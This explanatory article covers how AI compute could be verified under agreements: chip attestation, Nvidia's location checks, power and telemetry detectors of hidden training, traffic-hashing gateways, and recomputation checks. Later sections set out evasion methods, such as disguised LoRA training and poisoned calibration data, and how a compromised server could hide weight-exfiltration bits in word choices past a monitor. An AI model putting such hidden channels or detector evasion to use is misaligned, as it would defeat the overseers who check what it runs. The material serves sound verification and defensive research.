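Even a tamper-proof chip is useless for verification if one side distrusts its maker. American verifiers might accept attestation from an Nvidia GPU in China, but they would have little reason to accept it from a Chinese chip. China, in turn, worries about American chips. Its cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about whether its products contain backdoors that give the United States access, and Nvidia denies that they do, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

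A dishonest designer could cheat in ways that attestation can't detect, such as keeping a copy of the keys, signing malicious firmware or publishing false reference values. Firmware also helps measure itself, so malicious firmware could report the measurement of a clean version.

Baker and colleagues think these problems may be solvable. The two sides could cancel the designer's keys, give the verifier the authority to approve firmware, and produce the reference values together. To check the hardware, inspectors could take a random sample of chips, strip them layer by layer under a microscope, and compare the circuits with the published design. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The comparison would also miss a backdoor in the design itself, so the designer would have to disclose a great deal of valuable information.

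If the inspectors found a flaw in the hardware, nobody could patch it. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. But they acknowledge that existing features might be secure enough.

Any power to switch chips off would make distrust worse. The atomic energy agency can inspect a reactor but can't shut it down remotely. One FlexHEG proposal would require all or most of a group of governments to approve certain operations, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the problem by designing a verification system that doesn't need a processor both sides trust.

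### Nvidia's location checks

The checks now in commercial use verify simpler facts, such as a chip's identity and location. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. They can use this tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency. It covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. The tool had been largely optional until then, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*.

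The system judges a chip's location from data about the server and from communication delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports. The principle behind using delays is that no signal travels faster than light. If a server at a known place sends a challenge and receives the signed answer after a time *t*, the chip's distance *d* satisfies

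$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where *c* is the speed of light, 300 kilometres per millisecond. An answer after 2 milliseconds means that the chip is within 300 kilometres. Several servers in different places narrow this down. An operator can delay an answer and make the chip seem further away, but can't make it arrive early. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough for such a system, at a cost of under a million dollars over several years.

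In practice, signals travel more slowly through cables than light does through empty space, and network equipment adds further delay. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to show that a chip has left the country, but not to tell neighbouring data centers apart.

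The method also has the weaknesses of attestation. If someone steals a chip's key, a machine in a permitted place can answer as that chip. Voltgrid News reports a warning that a well-resourced adversary could make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't. Fleet Intelligence works with three generations of data center GPUs, but Nvidia supports attestation only on the two newest, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, not on the H100's generation. Nvidia has not announced when the requirement starts or what happens to providers that refuse. It will continue to visit customers' sites to check that the chips are still there.

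Knowing where a chip is does not show what it is running. A GPU in an approved building in Singapore passes the location check whether it is answering a local bank's questions or training an undeclared model for a customer on another continent. This distinction already matters under American rules that took effect on November 19, 2026. According to TechPowerUp, the rules require a licence to ship advanced accelerators to any data center, anywhere, that supplies large amounts of computing to companies in countries barred from buying the chips. Fleet Intelligence also collects readings of power use and activity, but these come from the chip and the operator's own server, so a verifier who doubts the operator would want an independent measurement.

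## Verifying the workload by measuring power from outside

A verifier who doubts both the chip and its owner can clamp their own current probe around the GPU's supply cable. The probe needs no software on the machine and no secret keys in the chip. As long as nobody tampers with the probe, the operator can change its readings only by changing what the GPU does. However, the probe measures only current, so the verifier has to infer the workload from how the current rises and falls.

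So far, researchers have mostly studied whether such signals can distinguish training from inference, because agreements on AI would often restrict training and allow inference.

### Why training looks different

A GPU training a language model repeats three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text and predicts each next token. In the backward pass, the GPU works back from the errors to compute how each weight should change. In the optimizer update, it changes the weights. Answering a user's question takes only the forward pass.

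The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a given text takes about three times as much energy as reading it. An evader can shift this energy use around in time but can't avoid it, as Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. But a verifier rarely knows how much text the machine processed. A GPU that trains on one million tokens uses about as much energy as one that reads three million, so the verifier can't tell from total energy alone whether the GPU was training.

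The pattern over time is more revealing. During the optimizer update, the GPU mostly moves numbers to and from memory, so its arithmetic units are less busy and the current dips. Gargiulo and Kulp found that this dip distinguishes training more clearly than any other feature of the signal. The current is fairly flat during the forward and backward passes.

Large clusters also have a slower cycle in their power draw, about one per second, because thousands of GPUs compute at the same time and then pause to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes hardware to smooth these swings, gives the example of a cluster that draws 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

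Inference has two phases, reading the prompt (prefill) and writing the reply (decode). Decode depends mainly on memory speed, but prefill keeps the arithmetic units busy, much as training does. Rahman and Tajdari measured 286 configurations of non-training work on one GPU, and in 35% of them the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic was in the same range as in training. A detector therefore has to measure timing as well as GPU load.

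### Readings from the chip itself

Nvidia's GPUs report their power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speeds through a software interface called NVML. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine such readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200. They used the recordings to train a random forest, a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

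Across the whole collection, the forest correctly identified whether a 30-second window contained training in 98.2% of cases. It wrongly flagged 3.1% of the windows without training. It was at least 99.4% accurate on a GPU model left out of its training data.

The forest was trained on other runs of the same evasion strategies, so the 98.2% doesn't measure its resistance to evasion. Rahman and Tajdari tested that separately. Over five rounds, they invented 20 families of disguise, improving the detector after each round. They then left one family at a time out of training and tested the detector on it.

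| Disguise missing from the training data | Training detected |
|---|---|
| Average of the 18 families designed without studying the detector | 95.2% |
| Average of all 20 families | 92.2% |
| Families that spread training over several GPUs | At least 99.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, by an attacker who had studied the detector | 87.4% |
| LoRA, by an attacker who had studied the detector | 42.6% |

LoRA is the hardest case to detect because it changes only a small adapter, and the attacker mixed these updates with a lot of inference. Once the detector had examples of a disguise, it caught every run that used it, so its weak point is disguises the verifier has not thought of.

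All of this assumes the readings are authentic, but the operator controls the software that collects them and could forge or replay them. Improving the detector would not prevent that. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge this and state that their results depend on hardware that protects and signs the telemetry.

An outside power meter can add information even when the GPU's telemetry is accurate. In a small side experiment, the researchers plugged a desktop computer into a consumer smart plug and compared the power at the wall with what the GPU reported. The gap was 68 to 80 watts with ordinary AI and scientific work, and 180 to 230 watts with four kinds of disguised training. It was larger because the disguise kept the computer's main processor busy, and the GPU's readings did not include that processor's power use.

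### A probe on the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp put their probe on one H200, a data center GPU. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights each, and of 25 non-AI tasks. Their detector, also a random forest, first classifies the work as AI or non-AI, then classifies AI work as training or inference. It does not use the overall strength of the signal and relies mainly on the shares of the signal's power at different frequencies.

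The detector chose the right class 97% of the time on models left out of its training data, compared with 55% for always guessing the most common class. Cutting the sampling rate to 1/256 of the original lowered accuracy by only about two percentage points, so a verifier may not need an expensive instrument.

They then recorded 680 traces of training disguised in four ways. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals over the seventeen models.

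| Disguise | Detector trained on no disguises | Detector trained on the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer update split into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowed-down training | 74–92% | 100% |
| Training mixed with inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| LoRA mixed with inference | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| The same, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

LoRA is again the hardest to catch. The update takes up only about 1% of a five-second recording, so it barely changes features that describe the recording as a whole. The added rule looks for the dip itself. It finds the lowest point of the current, averaged over a few hundredths of a second, and compares it with the typical level:

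$$\text{depth} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest level}}{\text{median level}}$$

If the current is normally 10 and falls to 3.2 during the update, the depth is 0.68, which was typical of the disguised LoRA recordings. The depth is close to 0 during forward and backward passes. An idle GPU also produces a dip, but with a different mix of frequencies, so the rule also checks the frequencies. Gargiulo and Kulp set the cutoff so that the rule caused no false alarms on the recordings they used to choose it, but it caused some on recordings they had held back.

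The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69% on the four models for which the researchers measured this. An evader would therefore need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPU-hours to train on the same number of tokens. The largest slowdown would hurt a company racing its competitors, but a government that wanted a secret model might accept it. LoRA also limits the evader because it adapts an existing model and restricts how much training can change it.

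Gargiulo and Kulp suggest that their probe makes evasion substantially harder than telemetry does, since it samples far more often. That is plausible, but their 48–88% can't be fairly compared with the 42.6% from telemetry, because only the attacker in the telemetry study had studied the detector. Their inference recordings also contain only prefill-style work, whereas a real chatbot spends much of its time decoding.

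### Learning only what the prover declared

Both of these detectors learn classes of work, so the verifier has to collect examples of training, including every disguise they can think of, and hope the detector also works on the prover's chips. Kimpson instead tried having the prover declare every workload and the verifier record what each one looks like on the prover's own GPU. Anything that doesn't match raises an alarm. The verifier needs no examples of hidden training to build this detector, and an evader has to imitate the declared work closely, not just avoid looking like training.

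The detector is an isolation forest. It cuts up the recordings at random, over and over, and counts how many cuts it takes to separate one five-second window from the rest. An unusual window separates quickly and gets a high score. A second set of recordings of declared work then fixes the alarm threshold τ, which is the level that 95% of their scores stay below:

$$\tau = Q_{0.95}\{s(x)\}$$

Here *s*(*x*) is the score of window *x*. An alarm requires scores above the threshold in three of five successive windows, which start a second apart.

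Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from an H200 running a small language model with 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. A detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows from each of five kinds of disguised training that were absent from its data. In one kind, training ran as a second process alongside the declared inference and used the capacity that inference left over.

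In the more realistic test, the detector ran continuously over a separate day of recordings. These contained 188 complete episodes, each lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, in which training alternated with declared inference. The detector was in alarm during all of them, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. An alarm was already on when 47 of the episodes started, so those are weaker evidence than the other 141. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

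The lowest-scoring window of the best-hidden run scored 0.658, only slightly above the threshold of 0.629. Choosing different calibration recordings could have raised the threshold to 0.641.

Undeclared scientific computing kept this detector in alarm 99.8% of the time, so an alarm doesn't mean that the GPU was training. Such alarms are correct under an agreement that requires the prover to declare every workload, but a cloud provider with thousands of customers would have a lot to declare. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to questions and perhaps an inspection before any accusation.

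Kimpson also rebuilt two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published recordings and tested them on his own recordings. The version built without disguised examples completely missed the best-hidden run. The version built with them caught it, but also classified every window of declared prefill as training. The rebuilt detector was less accurate than the original even on the original data (91% against 97%), so the rebuilding may have caused some of the errors. The test still shows a risk, because a verifier could not have known in advance which error to expect.

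A classifier did nearly as well as the isolation forest when its data included the declared work on the monitored GPU. It caught every window of the best-hidden run and wrongly flagged 1.5% of decode windows, while the isolation forest wrongly flagged 0.6%. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from recording the declared work on the GPU being monitored. Leaving examples of AI training out of the detector's data matters less for accuracy, but it means the verifier doesn't have to guess how someone might cheat.

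### When the reference recording is wrong

The verifier makes these reference recordings on hardware that the prover controls. If they are wrong, the detector can fail loudly or silently.

If inspectors record only decode and no idle time, the detector treats an idle GPU as anomalous. In Kimpson's test, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the idle period, which inspectors would easily notice. The failure is harder to notice if idle recordings are left out of the training set but included in the set used to fix the threshold. Their high scores then raise the threshold. In this case the detector missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so the machine would have looked honest to the inspectors.

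A dishonest prover can cause the same lack of alarms by running a little training while the inspectors record the calibration data. The threshold is set so that 95% of the calibration scores fall below it. The calibration set had 340 windows, so adding 18 windows of training makes training 5% of the new total and raises the threshold into the range of training scores. Hidden training that scores slightly lower then goes undetected. In the experiment, these 18 windows, or 90 seconds of training in about half an hour of recording, reduced detection of the best-hidden run from 100% to zero. Declared work also set off fewer alarms than before.

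A verifier can test the detector with a positive control, by running some training on purpose and checking that the detector flags it. A control using ordinary training would have exposed the mistake with the idle recordings, because that detector flagged only 0.17% of such training. But it would have missed the problem with the 18 windows, because the detector still flagged more than 99.6% of ordinary training and failed only on the kind that looked most like declared work. Kimpson therefore recommends controls that resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training would.

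Kimpson also advises spreading the recordings over several days. In an exploratory check, a reference made from about four minutes of decode flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Above all, the verifier has to witness the recordings and make sure the prover can't train during them. This brings back part of the original problem, since the verifier must know what the GPU is running to record a reference for it. Kimpson points to a parallel in arms control, where inspectors can compare a warhead with a template but find it hard to prove that the template is a real warhead.

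### From one GPU to a hundred thousand

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds tolerable. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs with a probe on each would have

$$\frac{100{,}000}{8.8} \approx 11{,}000$$

false alarms an hour, far more than any inspectorate could look into.

This figure could be much too high or much too low for a working cluster. Of the 8.8 hours, the GPU was idle for 8.35, and the only alarm came from that part. The detector watched declared decode for less than half an hour and raised no alarm. If false alarms come at random at a rate of λ an hour, the chance of seeing none in 0.475 hours is

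$$e^{-0.475\lambda}$$

which is 5% when λ is 6.3. The test therefore can't rule out six false alarms an hour on a busy GPU, or 630,000 an hour across the cluster. To show with the same confidence that the whole cluster would have at most one a day, a verifier would need about 7.2 million GPU-hours of honest work without an alarm. A cluster of this size runs that many in three days, but the verifier would have to be sure that those three days were honest.

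Monitoring only some of the GPUs would reduce the number of false alarms and could still detect a large training run, because such a run needs many GPUs. If a hidden run used 1,000 of the 100,000 GPUs, a random sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one GPU from the run. At the rate above, probes on those 299 would produce 34 false alarms an hour. The verifier could reduce this further by ignoring isolated alarms, since GPUs that train a model together should set off their alarms at the same time. But a software update might also set off many alarms at once, even if none of the monitored GPUs were part of a hidden run.

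Another option is a single meter for the whole facility. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data center and looked for the roughly once-a-second cycle in power use that synchronized training produces. The cycle speeds up and slows down as hardware heats up or one GPU lags behind, so they used a sonar method for tracking a drifting tone. It detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take only two readings a second.

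A rate of 1% per five-minute window would still mean about three false alarms a day at each facility, so Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows. For each one they calculate *p*, the share of training-free windows with a score at least as high, and turn it into a factor:

$$e = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{p}}$$

They multiply the factors together through the day and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A window with a *p* of 0.01 contributes a factor of 5, so five in a row are enough (5⁵ = 3,125). An unremarkable window with a *p* of 0.5 contributes a factor of 0.7, which lowers the product. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, this method raised three false alarms. That false-alarm rate applies to each facility rather than each GPU.

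The team also simulated eight ways of hiding the cycle. Only one seriously weakened the method: varying the amount of work in each training step by an extreme amount. The most effective version of this hid the cycle in 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of the runs over a full day. In a trial with a very small language model, this version needed 93% more computation to reach the same quality, and a less effective version needed 267% more. It is unknown whether a frontier model would need as much extra computation.

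This is the most promising answer to the false-alarm problem, but it comes from simulated power data, and the researchers have not checked their own model of inference against measurements. The signal may also be missing for an innocent reason. Large power swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid, so operators want to remove them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that fills the pauses with dummy calculations, and reports that it "completely mitigated" the pulses from training on a large cluster. The rack-level hardware in *EasyRider* spreads an 80% drop in power over tens of seconds.

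Kimpson and colleagues reply that the verifier can move the meter between the energy store and the chips, where the load is still uneven. That should work against a battery but not against smoothing software, which evens out the load on the GPUs themselves. In the simulations, raising the power during the pauses did not defeat the method, but nobody has tried the method on a cluster that runs such software.

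### The kind of work but not the amount

Some agreements would limit how much computation goes into a model. A power meter is poorly suited to checking this, because the energy an operation uses varies with the numbers being multiplied and their format.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that a 16-bit operation on an A100 GPU used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. The least energy they found for a hidden operation was 0.51 picojoules, in an 8-bit format. If a prover declares 100 16-bit operations, the verifier has to accept a reading of up to 219 picojoules. But the prover can do the declared work on numbers that require only 110 picojoules, which leaves 109, enough for more than 200 hidden 8-bit operations.

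The hidden work must also fit into the machine's free time. Given both limits, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that power measurements alone can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times what the machine could do in the declared format. The figure can exceed 1 because the 8-bit format is faster. This worst case may be impossible to reach in practice, but they built an example that hid work equal to 0.41 of the machine's capacity.

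The limit falls to 0.059 only if the verifier reruns the declared work on their own hardware and knows the clock speed of the prover's chip. No available method can establish that speed independently. The figure also assumes that the hidden work resembles one of two language-model calculations that the team measured. The energy reading is therefore much more useful alongside other checks than by itself.

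### What remains untested

The two probe studies each used one GPU of the same type, and Kimpson used only one small language model. Rahman and Tajdari tested more types of hardware, but never more than eight GPUs at a time. Each team lists this as a limitation. Frontier training uses thousands of GPUs. That could make the training easier to detect because the GPUs work in step, or harder because a shared power supply mixes their signals.

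The evaders in these experiments were also mostly less capable than real ones would be. Rahman and Tajdari describe an attacker who knows the detector's inner workings as a "disaster scenario for governance". A forum post, *whitebox evasion is the baseline for gpu workload*, objects that this would be the normal situation under a treaty. Rival states would each insist on inspecting the detector, so the evader would get a copy without stealing it. This objection is convincing, and it makes the 42.6% and 87.4% more relevant to a treaty than the 98.2%. The post proposes publishing the method and keeping only the times and random choices of the measurements secret. It adds that the expense and delay of evasion deter companies that want to make money, but not an actor willing to accept both.

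Kimpson's evaders did not adapt to his detector, and he did not test LoRA mixed with inference, the disguise that worked best in the other two studies. Because his detector checks for any departure from declared work, it may handle a new disguise better than a detector that has learned to recognize training, but no experiment yet supports this.

A probe on every supply cable also requires far more access than reading telemetry over a network. Somebody has to install the probes, protect them from tampering and account for power that reaches the GPU by another path, such as the slot it plugs into. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the authority would probably have to monitor the site continuously. But they point out that an operator can't evade the probe without substantially changing how the workload runs. A meter at the rack or the building's power input would be much easier to install and guard,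 which is one reason Kimpson and colleagues focus on it.

None of these instruments covers an undeclared data center. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) calculates that even 16 H100s draw about as much power as 20 American homes, so a utility could often find them unless they are behind the meter of a much larger customer.

The classes are also broad. A probe might show that a GPU is serving a language model rather than training one, but none of these studies tested whether a probe could tell the declared model from another of similar size. A prover who declared a harmless model and ran a dangerous one might pass. To catch this substitution, a verifier would need evidence about the data going into and out of the machine.

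## Verifying the workload by recording traffic and repeating computations

The traffic that already crosses a data center's boundary can help verify what its hardware is running. Prompts and files go in through a limited number of cables, and answers come out. The prover could be required to commit to all of this traffic as it passes, and the verifier could later have a random sample of the computations repeated on other machines. If the prover ran something other than the declared model, the repeated outputs won't match the recorded ones. The verifier doesn't have to trust the prover's chips or interpret sensor readings.

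The commitment is a hash of the data, so the prover can't alter a record afterwards without being detected. The verifier receives only the hashes, so the data stay secret.

### A gateway that neither side has to trust

Cankaya and colleagues designed a gateway that would collect these hashes. It would sit on the links between the cluster and the outside world, just behind the point where the data center decrypts internet traffic. A large site would need many gateways, because every link has to pass through one.

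The packets that carry the messages have other parts that could hide information, so hashing the messages is not enough. For example, a computer that opens a connection picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, and a dishonest prover could use that choice to send almost 15 bits per connection. The gateway therefore cleans the traffic before letting it out.

The procedure begins with random numbers that both sides generate together. Suppose the prover's device picks 1011 and the verifier's picks 0110. Each sends the other a hash of its number, then both reveal the numbers. In practice the numbers are much longer, so they can't be guessed from their hashes. The gateway combines them by writing a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 elsewhere, which gives 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

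The gateway overwrites the port numbers and other free fields with these random numbers and sets unused padding to zero. It keeps a table of its changes so that replies still reach the right connection. A fixed rule for filling in the fields would also remove the hidden messages, but it would make connections predictable and so easier for outsiders to hijack.

A prover could also hide information in the gaps between packets, or in the order it sends packets from different connections. To prevent this, the gateway holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule and in a fixed order.

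The gateway then hashes the message contents in groups of packets and sends the hashes to the verifier over a separate optical fibre. The verifier owns the processor that calculates the hashes, so the prover needs to know that it isn't also sending out secrets. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover a copy of everything on that fibre. The prover recalculates the hashes and confirms that nothing else is leaving. To stop the processor from signalling through the timing of the hashes, a device owned by the prover forwards them at regular intervals. The verifier uses another splitter to check that this device hasn't changed them. Each side therefore has to trust only its own electronics and some glass components that both can inspect.

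The prover stores the original data, with a list of which answers each hash covers. Suppose each packet carries one token and each hash covers 150 packets. If the first answer has 120 tokens and the second has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier challenges that hash, the prover submits both answers to a sealed checking facility, not to the verifier. The facility rebuilds the 150 packets, compares their hash with the challenged one and repeats the computation.

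*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes equipping this facility with three independent computers, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. No result leaves the facility unless all three computers agree on it. Each computer can run the heavy calculation on an ordinary, untrusted AI chip, as long as the chip never receives the prover's claimed output, which it could copy instead of doing the calculation. The facility could instead rely on attestation, which has the weaknesses described earlier.

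Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues' Python simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data center typically carries 100 gigabits per second. Similar components already exist, however. Stock exchanges use similar taps to keep records of trades, and other researchers have built a device that cleans packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months.

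The design also assumes that guards or sensors watch the site and that data can leave only through the gateway, so it depends on blocking the radio, power-line and other physical paths covered earlier.

### How many records to check

The formula for inspecting racks for hidden hardware, $1 - (1-p)^n$, also works for records, with *p* as the share that are false and *n* as the number of random checks. Each check costs a little computing instead of millions of dollars. For a 99% chance of finding a false record when 1% of them are false, the verifier needs

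$$n = \frac{\ln 0.01}{\ln 0.99} \approx 458.2$$

or 459 checks. The number is the same whether the data center handled a million requests or a trillion.

This assumes that a check always detects a false record. If checks detect only a fraction *d* of false records, *pd* replaces *p* in the formula.

| False records | Checks needed if each is reliable | Checks needed if each catches half |
|---|---|---|
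| 1% | 459 | 919 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 9,209 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 92,102 |

In a large cluster, a small percentage of the records can represent a lot of computing. If every record represents the same amount of computing, 1% of the records from 100,000 GPUs equals the work of 1,000 GPUs.

False alarms are a bigger problem than the number of checks. If each check wrongly flags 1% of honest records, 459 checks have a 99% chance of flagging an honest prover, the same as their chance of catching a prover who falsified 1% of records. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 1%, each check may wrongly flag only about one honest record in 46,000. Sampling therefore depends on how well a checker can repeat a computation.

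### Why a repeated computation can give a different answer

Computers round after every addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. A GPU splits long sums among many threads, and how it splits them depends partly on how many requests it is processing together.

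These differences are tiny, but they can change which token a language model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness.

Their method for checking answers avoids this divergence by feeding the prover's finished answer through the trusted model in one pass, instead of generating a new one. The checker works out which token the model would have produced next at each position, so a single mismatch doesn't affect the rest of the comparison. Processing a finished answer is also three to five times as fast as generating one.

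The checker also has to reproduce the deliberate randomness. Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, using a stream of random numbers that a starting number, the seed, fully determines. In a common method called Gumbel-Max sampling, the model gives every candidate token a score $\ell_i$, the software adds a random number $g_i$ multiplied by a temperature *T*, and the token with the highest total wins:

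$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

Suppose the checker's totals are 8.31 for "cat", 8.30 for "dog" and 5.10 for "car". If the prover's answer is "dog", rounding is a plausible explanation, because the gap from "cat" is only 0.01. Rounding is very unlikely to explain an answer of "car", where the gap is 3.21. Karvonen and colleagues average these gaps over many tokens and compare the result with the average for honest runs.

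With the same seed, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The researchers then tested, on three models with 8 to 30 billion weights, whether the method could detect a provider secretly running a cheaper version of the declared model. The method identified a version with its weights rounded to 4 bits almost perfectly from 300 tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect a model that stored its working memory of the conversation in 8 bits.

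Small changes are harder to detect when honest answers vary more. When the honest runs came from different types of GPU, the basic method couldn't reliably distinguish a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 in the largest model, which uses a mixture-of-experts design. Giving more weight to rare large gaps solved this.

Sharing the seed makes the check much harder to cheat. A simpler test checks only whether the tokens' average probability is about right. A provider running a 4-bit model can pass it by adjusting the temperature until the average matches. The simpler test did little better than chance after this adjustment, while the seed-based test still worked.

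Karvonen and colleagues also compared compressed copies of the model's internal values instead of its tokens. This method identified the 4-bit model from only two tokens, but the prover has to save the values during the original run. The comparison also doesn't show that the model chose the text, because a prover could write any text, run it through the declared model and submit perfectly matching internal values.

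### Messages hidden in the choice of words

A checker that tolerates rounding differences lets a dishonest prover hide information in its output. Whenever "cat" and "dog" are nearly tied as the next word, the prover can choose "cat" to send a 0 and "dog" to send a 1. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) aims to limit how much a compromised server could leak this way. The paper addresses weight theft, but the same limit applies to a prover smuggling out the results of undeclared work.

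They define the problem as a game. The attacker controls the server and receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights. The attacker hides the string in an answer. A checker, called the warden, sees the answer and the seed and may flag it. If it doesn't, an accomplice outside tries to recover the string. A warden is secure if it meets two conditions:

$$\Pr[\text{honest answer flagged}] \le \alpha, \qquad \Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - 2^{-n} \le \varepsilon$$

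The term $2^{-n}$ is the accomplice's chance of guessing the string. The accomplice knows the seed in one version of the game but not in a harder version.

The warden decides what to flag by estimating how likely an honest server would be to produce each token with that seed. Rinberg and colleagues give an estimator for each of the two common sampling methods.

The first is for Gumbel-Max sampling. It asks how likely rounding is to have closed the gap Δ between the expected token and the actual one. If the rounding error in each total has a standard deviation of σ, the chance is roughly

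$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.1, the chance is 47% for "dog" in the example above and practically zero for "car".

The other estimator is for inverse probability sampling, which places the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. The seed determines a point on the line, and the sampler selects the token at that point. Suppose "cat" covers 0 to 0.5, "dog" 0.5 to 0.8 and "car" 0.8 to 1, and the point is 0.499. The sampler selects "cat", but a slight shift in the boundary would change the result to "dog". The estimator centers a narrow bell curve on the point and measures how much of the curve's area falls on each token. With a standard deviation of 0.001, "cat" gets 84%, "dog" 16% and "car" almost nothing.

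A token is "safe" if its estimate is high enough, "suspicious" if its estimate is low but it is among the model's top few choices, and "dangerous" otherwise. This limits the information each token can carry. If eight choices are possible, a token can carry at most 3 bits, compared with about 17 bits for a free choice from the whole vocabulary.

Rinberg and colleagues tested only the Gumbel-Max estimator, on answers to 500 real chat prompts from each of four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 30 billion weights. For the largest model, the method left an attacker less than 0.5% of the original capacity to leak data. If a server sends out 1,000 gigabytes a day, leaking a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of one. The paper gives two different false-positive rates, below 1% in the abstract and 0.01% in the list of contributions. A rate of 1% would cause far too many false alarms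 for the sampling scheme above.

The remaining 0.5% is about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate what this means for 200,000 GPUs producing 2,000 tokens per second each:

$$200{,}000 \times 2{,}000 \times 0.1 = 40 \text{ million bits per second}$$

At that rate, a terabyte would leak in 2.3 days. This worst case assumes that every GPU is fully busy and the attacker controls every answer, but the rate is 8,000 times the 5 kb/s that MIRI uses as an example of a cap on physical channels. A prover with a well-shielded site would find it much easier to hide information in ordinary answers than to leak it through physical channels.

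### A test that can run indefinitely

An attacker can lower the risk of detection by leaking less data in each answer and taking longer. A checker therefore has to combine weak evidence from many answers, but repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. An ordinary test with a 1% false-alarm rate, repeated every day on fresh data, has a 97% chance of wrongly flagging an honest server within a year.

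An anytime-valid test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below a fixed limit, no matter how often the monitor checks the results or when it stops. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) presents such a test for detecting stolen weights. It works like a series of fair bets. The monitor starts with one point and, before seeing each answer, bets that the answer will contain a suspicious mismatch.

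Suppose at most 10% of an honest server's answers contain such a mismatch. The monitor could multiply its points by 4 when one appears and by 2/3 when none does. With an honest server the expected factor is at most

$$0.1 \times 4 + 0.9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 1$$

so the points don't tend to grow, however long the betting goes on. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville then guarantees that the chance of ever reaching 200 points is at most 1 in 200. If an attacker's messages raise the share of mismatches to 40%, the points grow by about 36% per answer and typically reach 200 after about 17 answers.

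The real monitor adjusts its bets as it learns from earlier answers. It also runs seven series of bets at once, each with a different definition of a suspicious mismatch, and averages their points. The definitions differ in how wide the gap between the two leading tokens must be, because rounding rarely causes a mismatch when the gap is wide. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated the honest rates from trusted answers. Allowing for errors in those estimates, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This guarantee holds only while the prompts, model and software stay similar to those in the trusted sample.

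The tests covered four models with 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers each. An attacker who didn't know the seed and hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token was caught in every stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed could restrict the changes to near-ties and was much harder to catch.

| Model | Hidden bits per token | Streams in which the monitor caught the attacker |
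|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.010 | 5.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.036 | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.018 | 45.9% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.046 | 1.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.030 | 0% |

The last two are mixture-of-experts models. Their honest answers contained more mismatches with wide gaps, which made the attacker harder to detect. The monitor raised no false alarms on any of the four models.

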